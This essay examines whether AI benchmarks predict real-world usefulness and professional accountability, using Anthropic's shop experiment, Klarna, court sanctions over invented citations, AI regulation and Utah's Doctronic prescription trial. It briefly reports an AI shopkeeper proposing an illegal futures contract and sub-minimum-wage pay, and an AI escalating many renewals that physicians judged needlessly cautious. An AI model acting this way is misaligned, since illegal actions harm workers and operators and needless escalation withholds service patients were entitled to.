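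Andon Labs already had a benchmark for nearly the same job. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. That average would have led a reader to expect a profit, but the simulated customers only changed how much they bought as prices changed, whereas Anthropic's staff haggled and tried to trick the shopkeeper. The individual runs gave more warning than the average, since every model had some that went badly wrong.

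In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop, which expanded to New York and London. The models had better records of what each item cost and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic gives much of the credit to these procedures, and less to a second AI agent it had appointed chief executive of the shop. The shopkeeper still considered a contract to buy onions at a later date for a price fixed in advance, which US law bans, and proposed hiring a security guard for less than the minimum wage. Because the models and the procedures changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

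### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. The company said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. It also said that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11.

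In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach one. This was only a partial reversal, as Klarna said later that year that its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

The shortfall seems to have come largely from how performance was measured. If Klarna's assistant passes difficult cases to people, its conversations will be shorter and its customers easier to satisfy, even if it is no better than a person at handling any given case. Poor service for customers with disputed payments can also have little effect on an average over millions of simple questions. Klarna hasn't published results by type of case, so outsiders can't check either possibility.

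The closest test to Klarna's case was *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has models serve simulated customers under a company's rules. It appeared four months after Klarna's announcement. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. These results would have been a useful warning about Klarna's harder cases, but not about the simple ones. GDPval would not have helped, because it leaves out conversations with customers.

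Even a weak model can be useful when people still handle the conversation. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced agents gained the most. The assistant used a model from the GPT-3 family, which scores far below Claude 3.7 Sonnet on any benchmark. It still helped these agents, while the better model slowed METR's developers. Differences between settings can affect results more than a large difference in benchmark scores.

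### Have higher scores been followed by better results?

Within the same kind of work, results have mostly improved as scores have risen. METR's estimates moved from a slowdown to a probable speedup, and Anthropic's shop stopped losing money most weeks. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%, and that adding one kind of agent brought the increase to 140% and adding the second brought it to 180%. They also found that the effects followed the timing of major model launches.

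He et al., by contrast, found that developers who used AI did not pull further ahead of those who didn't after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, all of which brought higher coding scores. Their gains instead grew with how much they had used AI. This is weak evidence against an effect of better models, because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release, and the comparison would miss any improvement that reached everyone at once. The result still suggests that some of the progress elsewhere may come from practice and better procedures.

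Economy-wide data show little effect so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found no break in US productivity growth, and no sign of transformation in seven of the 12 series it tracks as of May 2026. But the lab was looking for explosive growth, a very demanding standard. If a field that makes up 3% of the economy produced 30% more, total output would rise by only about 0.9%, probably over several years.

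A rising score is a reasonable sign that models will become more useful for similar work, but a poor guide to how much more. None of these studies randomly assigned workers to higher-scoring or lower-scoring models, which would be the most direct test. Such a test might also solve METR's recruitment problem, since developers who refuse to give up AI for half their tasks may accept random assignment to this year's model or last year's.

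## Can a benchmark show that an AI can carry professional responsibility?

Claude wrote the million lines of Rust in Bun, but Jarred Sumner decided to merge them, and users can complain to him and Anthropic. Professionals answer for their work in a stricter sense, because courts and licensing bodies enforce their duties to clients and the public.

A property lawyer handling the purchase of a shop owes the client reasonable care, which courts usually judge by what a competent lawyer would have done. The client can sue if the lawyer misses a neighbour's right to drive lorries across the yard. The lawyer must not tell a rival buyer what the client plans to offer, and must refuse if the client wants the contract to state a false price to reduce the tax. The bank also relies on documents the lawyer signs. A disciplinary body can take away the lawyer's right to practise.

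The finished contract is evidence about only some of the lawyer's professional responsibilities. For example, it reads the same whether or not the lawyer told the rival buyer about the offer.

### Who has authority over a problem?

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to deal with a class of problems. Members of a profession with jurisdiction decide what kind of problem a client has, reason about it and act on it. That classification determines which standards apply. Hua and colleagues, who draw on Abbott, give the example of a table of figures compiled from a set of reports. Compiling it could be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, and a grader who saw only the table couldn't tell which.

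Abbott also observed that the legal boundaries between occupations are much clearer than the boundaries in the workplace, where experienced subordinates learn many of the professional's skills. A paralegal may draft better leases than the lawyer who signs them. Jurisdiction has therefore never matched ability exactly, and an AI wouldn't gain it just by drafting the best leases.

Another sociologist, Eliot Freidson, examined what professions offer in return for this privilege. *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001) contrasts work controlled by customers or managers with work controlled by the occupation. Members of a profession decide who is qualified and judge one another's work, and the public expects them to put the quality of the work above what a client or employer wants, as when an auditor refuses to approve misleading accounts. Professions don't always keep this bargain, and Freidson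 had found decades earlier that doctors tended to stop sending patients to a bad colleague rather than take formal action.

### Is answering for the work part of competence?

On one view, responsibility is part of professional competence. Professionals who know they will have to defend a decision ask more questions, admit doubt and sometimes decline to deliver anything. An auditor with too little evidence should withhold the usual opinion, but a benchmark that scores finished files rarely rewards a model for declining to produce one. If competence includes this kind of judgment, no score on deliverables can demonstrate competence.

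That conclusion holds for deliverables, but researchers can test much of the behaviour in other ways. They could have a simulated client ask for a false price, or a rival ask for the client's offer, and count how often the model complies. ORGWorld already fails agents that take prohibited actions.

These tests still couldn't give the model anything to lose, since a court can't fine it and it has no career to protect. The threat of punishment probably makes professionals more careful, but lawyers who risk their licences have still cited nonexistent cases in court filings, so the lack of such a threat may not be a serious defect in the tests.

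On the opposing view, accountability is an arrangement that people and institutions can supply. A trainee's letters go out under a supervisor's name, an employer generally pays for its staff's negligence, and an insurer may reimburse the employer. A surgeon is just as skilled the day after their licence lapses, so a model's lack of legal standing is no evidence about its ability.

This is right about legal standing, but whoever accepts responsibility for a model's work must be able to catch its errors or pay for them, and both depend on how good the model is. Professionals took an average of 109 minutes to review one of GPT-5's files on GDPval. A supervisor with five minutes per file can take the blame for a mistake but is unlikely to prevent it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

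### Who answered for AI's mistakes?

A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument, found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

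Lawyers have faced professional penalties as well. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed the filing without checking the cases. The judge did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools but held that they must make sure their filings are accurate. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines weren't deterring lawyers from citing cases invented by AI. The judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

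Deloitte's penalty for a faulty report was commercial, a refund of the final instalment of its fee. The report, which the Australian government had commissioned for about A$440,000, examined a system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o and removed an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment.

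None of these outcomes depended on how good the model was in general. Air Canada would have owed the same money if its chatbot had answered a million other questions correctly. The outcomes support the view that institutions can supply accountability, but they did so after the responsible people had failed to prevent the errors. The errors were also easy to prove once someone looked, whereas a patient who stays on an outdated drug for years may never realise there is anything to complain about.

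### What may a company claim?

Regulators can restrict what companies claim or offer before anyone is harmed. DoNotPay advertised its online subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that the company had never tested whether the service performed at a human lawyer's level and hadn't retained attorneys to check its legal features. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the charges, but agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers.

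The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, lets DoNotPay compare its service with a professional's only if it has evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods the profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. There must also be enough evidence, judged alongside other relevant research, to show the claim is true. DoNotPay must keep any test results or complaints, whether they support or contradict its claims. One commenter wanted the company to publish disclaimers about inaccurate advice instead, but the FTC declined because the order already required proof before any claim.

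The order binds only DoNotPay, but its standard is useful for judging other claims. GDPval's blind comparisons by experienced lawyers would partly support a claim that a model drafts good legal documents, but would only weakly support a claim that it operates like a lawyer, which under the order includes applying the law to each subscriber's circumstances. The legal profession also probably does not accept any task suite as a reliable test of a lawyer.

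State law in California already barred people from using titles and phrases that falsely imply a health care licence. AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends those rules to companies that develop or deploy AI, and covers both their advertising and the system's output. A company therefore breaks the law if its chatbot presents itself as a licensed doctor, however good the chatbot's advice is.

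Illinois went further in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, under some conditions, for tasks such as preparing notes, but they remain fully responsible for the output. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

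A higher benchmark score might help a company meet the FTC's standard, but it wouldn't be a defence in California or Illinois, where the laws make no exception for AI that performs well. Critics of the Illinois law can fairly object that people who can't find a therapist may lose useful help. A regulator who wanted to allow such help would need evidence that the AI was good enough and a way to hold someone responsible when it wasn't. Utah has been trying to establish both for a much narrower medical task.

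### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive rules so companies can test AI under supervision. Doctronic, which offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors, applied to have its AI renew prescriptions. The office and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025, which can be extended by up to 12 more months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The service opened in January 2026.

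The agreement covers 192 drugs, from vitamins and antihistamines to blood thinners and a drug for irregular heart rhythms. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. Under the agreement, doctors review less of the AI's work as the trial proceeds.

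| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts describe different terms. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a stricter requirement, under which physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a much looser one, under which only 10% of cases would be checked in phase two. The Office can amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed.

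In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the trial's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every refill requires clinical reassessment, because doses may need adjusting and patients may otherwise stay on poor treatments for months or years. Doctronic's proposal had described renewals as "repetitive administrative tasks".

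This is a dispute about jurisdiction in Abbott's sense, because doctors have a strong claim to control renewals only if the work is clinical. Doctronic weakened its own description by promising an assessment that mirrors a physician's decision-making. But it also noted in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. If so, the board was comparing the AI with a more careful renewal than many patients receive.

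The state declined to suspend the trial. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. They invited board members to examine the data, and the Office later formed a joint working group with the board.

### Who answers for an AI's prescription?

The agreement divides responsibilities that a prescribing doctor would normally carry alone. Utah's licensing division agreed not to pursue Doctronic's AI for unlicensed practice, and not to discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who never dealt with the patient and who faces no professional penalty for relying on the AI. Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must cover the state offices' costs from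 any claims.

Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for the AI, though the agreement doesn't require it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts haven't settled whether the company would be liable in the way a prescribing doctor is (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

Insurance can pay for harm without proof that the AI is safe, but an insurer needs to know the error rate to set a sensible price. Suppose a serious error costs $500,000 on average. At one serious error in 100,000 renewals, the expected cost is $5 per renewal. At one in 10,000, it is $50, more than the $39 that Doctronic charges for a video visit with a doctor. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without a serious error. The first two phases cover only 1,250 patients. With one renewal each and no serious errors, the rate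 could still be as high as 0.24%, which would make the expected cost $1,200 per renewal.

### What did the first reviews find?

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases and sided with the AI in most of them, so at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

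The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because only the disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If second reviewers had also examined the renewals that the first reviewers approved, they might have questioned some of them.

Physicians thought the AI was right to escalate 69% of the cases it passed on, and too cautious in the other 31%. The Office welcomed this caution in a new system, but it reduces the benefit. The AI escalated 28% of all requests, so about 9% of all requests went to a doctor who thought the escalation unnecessary.

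The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has started an independent review. The physicians judged cases on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed a problem it never asked about. The agreement doesn't require access to the patient's full medical record. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to add this requirement, partly by comparing the information available in the trial with what clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions.

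About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found potential vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system, but the Office judged that the safeguards greatly limited the danger to typical users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

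ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every refill in July. These results are therefore encouraging evidence for the AI working with a physician's approval, but they can't show what would happen without that approval.

Utah has already extended the approach. A second trial covers psychiatric refills and, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, also waives some licensing enforcement while preserving patients' legal remedies. In October 2026 the state approved three more. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The acne trial, run by Nolla Health, also has three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).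 The renewal results are limited evidence for AI-issued first prescriptions, because choosing a patient's first treatment is a larger step than continuing one that a doctor chose.

### How does this evidence compare with a task suite's?

Doctronic's application included something close to a benchmark, a comparison of its AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care cases. The company reported the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. Urgent care involves different decisions from renewing a long-term prescription, so the result couldn't show that the AI would handle renewals well. Utah allowed the trial to begin but required physicians to review the AI's work on real requests.

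| | Utah's trial | A typical professional task suite |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Requests from real patients | Assignments that experts write or adapt |
| Information | The AI questions the patient and checks prescription records | The test maker supplies most of it |
| What reviewers judge | The decision, the medical history and the reasoning | The deliverable |
| When the AI is unsure | It must escalate, and physicians judge whether it was right to | Declining the task usually earns nothing |
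| If something goes wrong | The patient can sue, and the state can end the trial | The model loses points |

The Utah trial's evidence is much more directly relevant than GDPval's to whether to let this AI renew prescriptions, but GDPval is the better study in some respects. Its graders compare the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which, whereas Utah's reviewers know they are checking an AI and have no human renewals to compare it with. Utah's agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for moving to the next phase. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but a systematic review of patients' outcomes comes only in phase three.

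Phase three may also miss rare errors. If the AI made five serious errors in a month, a random 10% sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one, and a 5% sample about a 23% chance. The reviewing physician would still have to notice the error. Utah could improve those odds by sampling more heavily from riskier drugs, such as blood thinners.

Even good results may not hold for long, because the system can change. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. TechTarget reports that Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which vendors change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Task suites are well suited to checking such changes. Doctronic could assemble a fixed set of past requests, including ones that the AI was right to escalate, and test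 every new version on it before release. The state could then return to full physician review whenever a new version approved a request it should have escalated.
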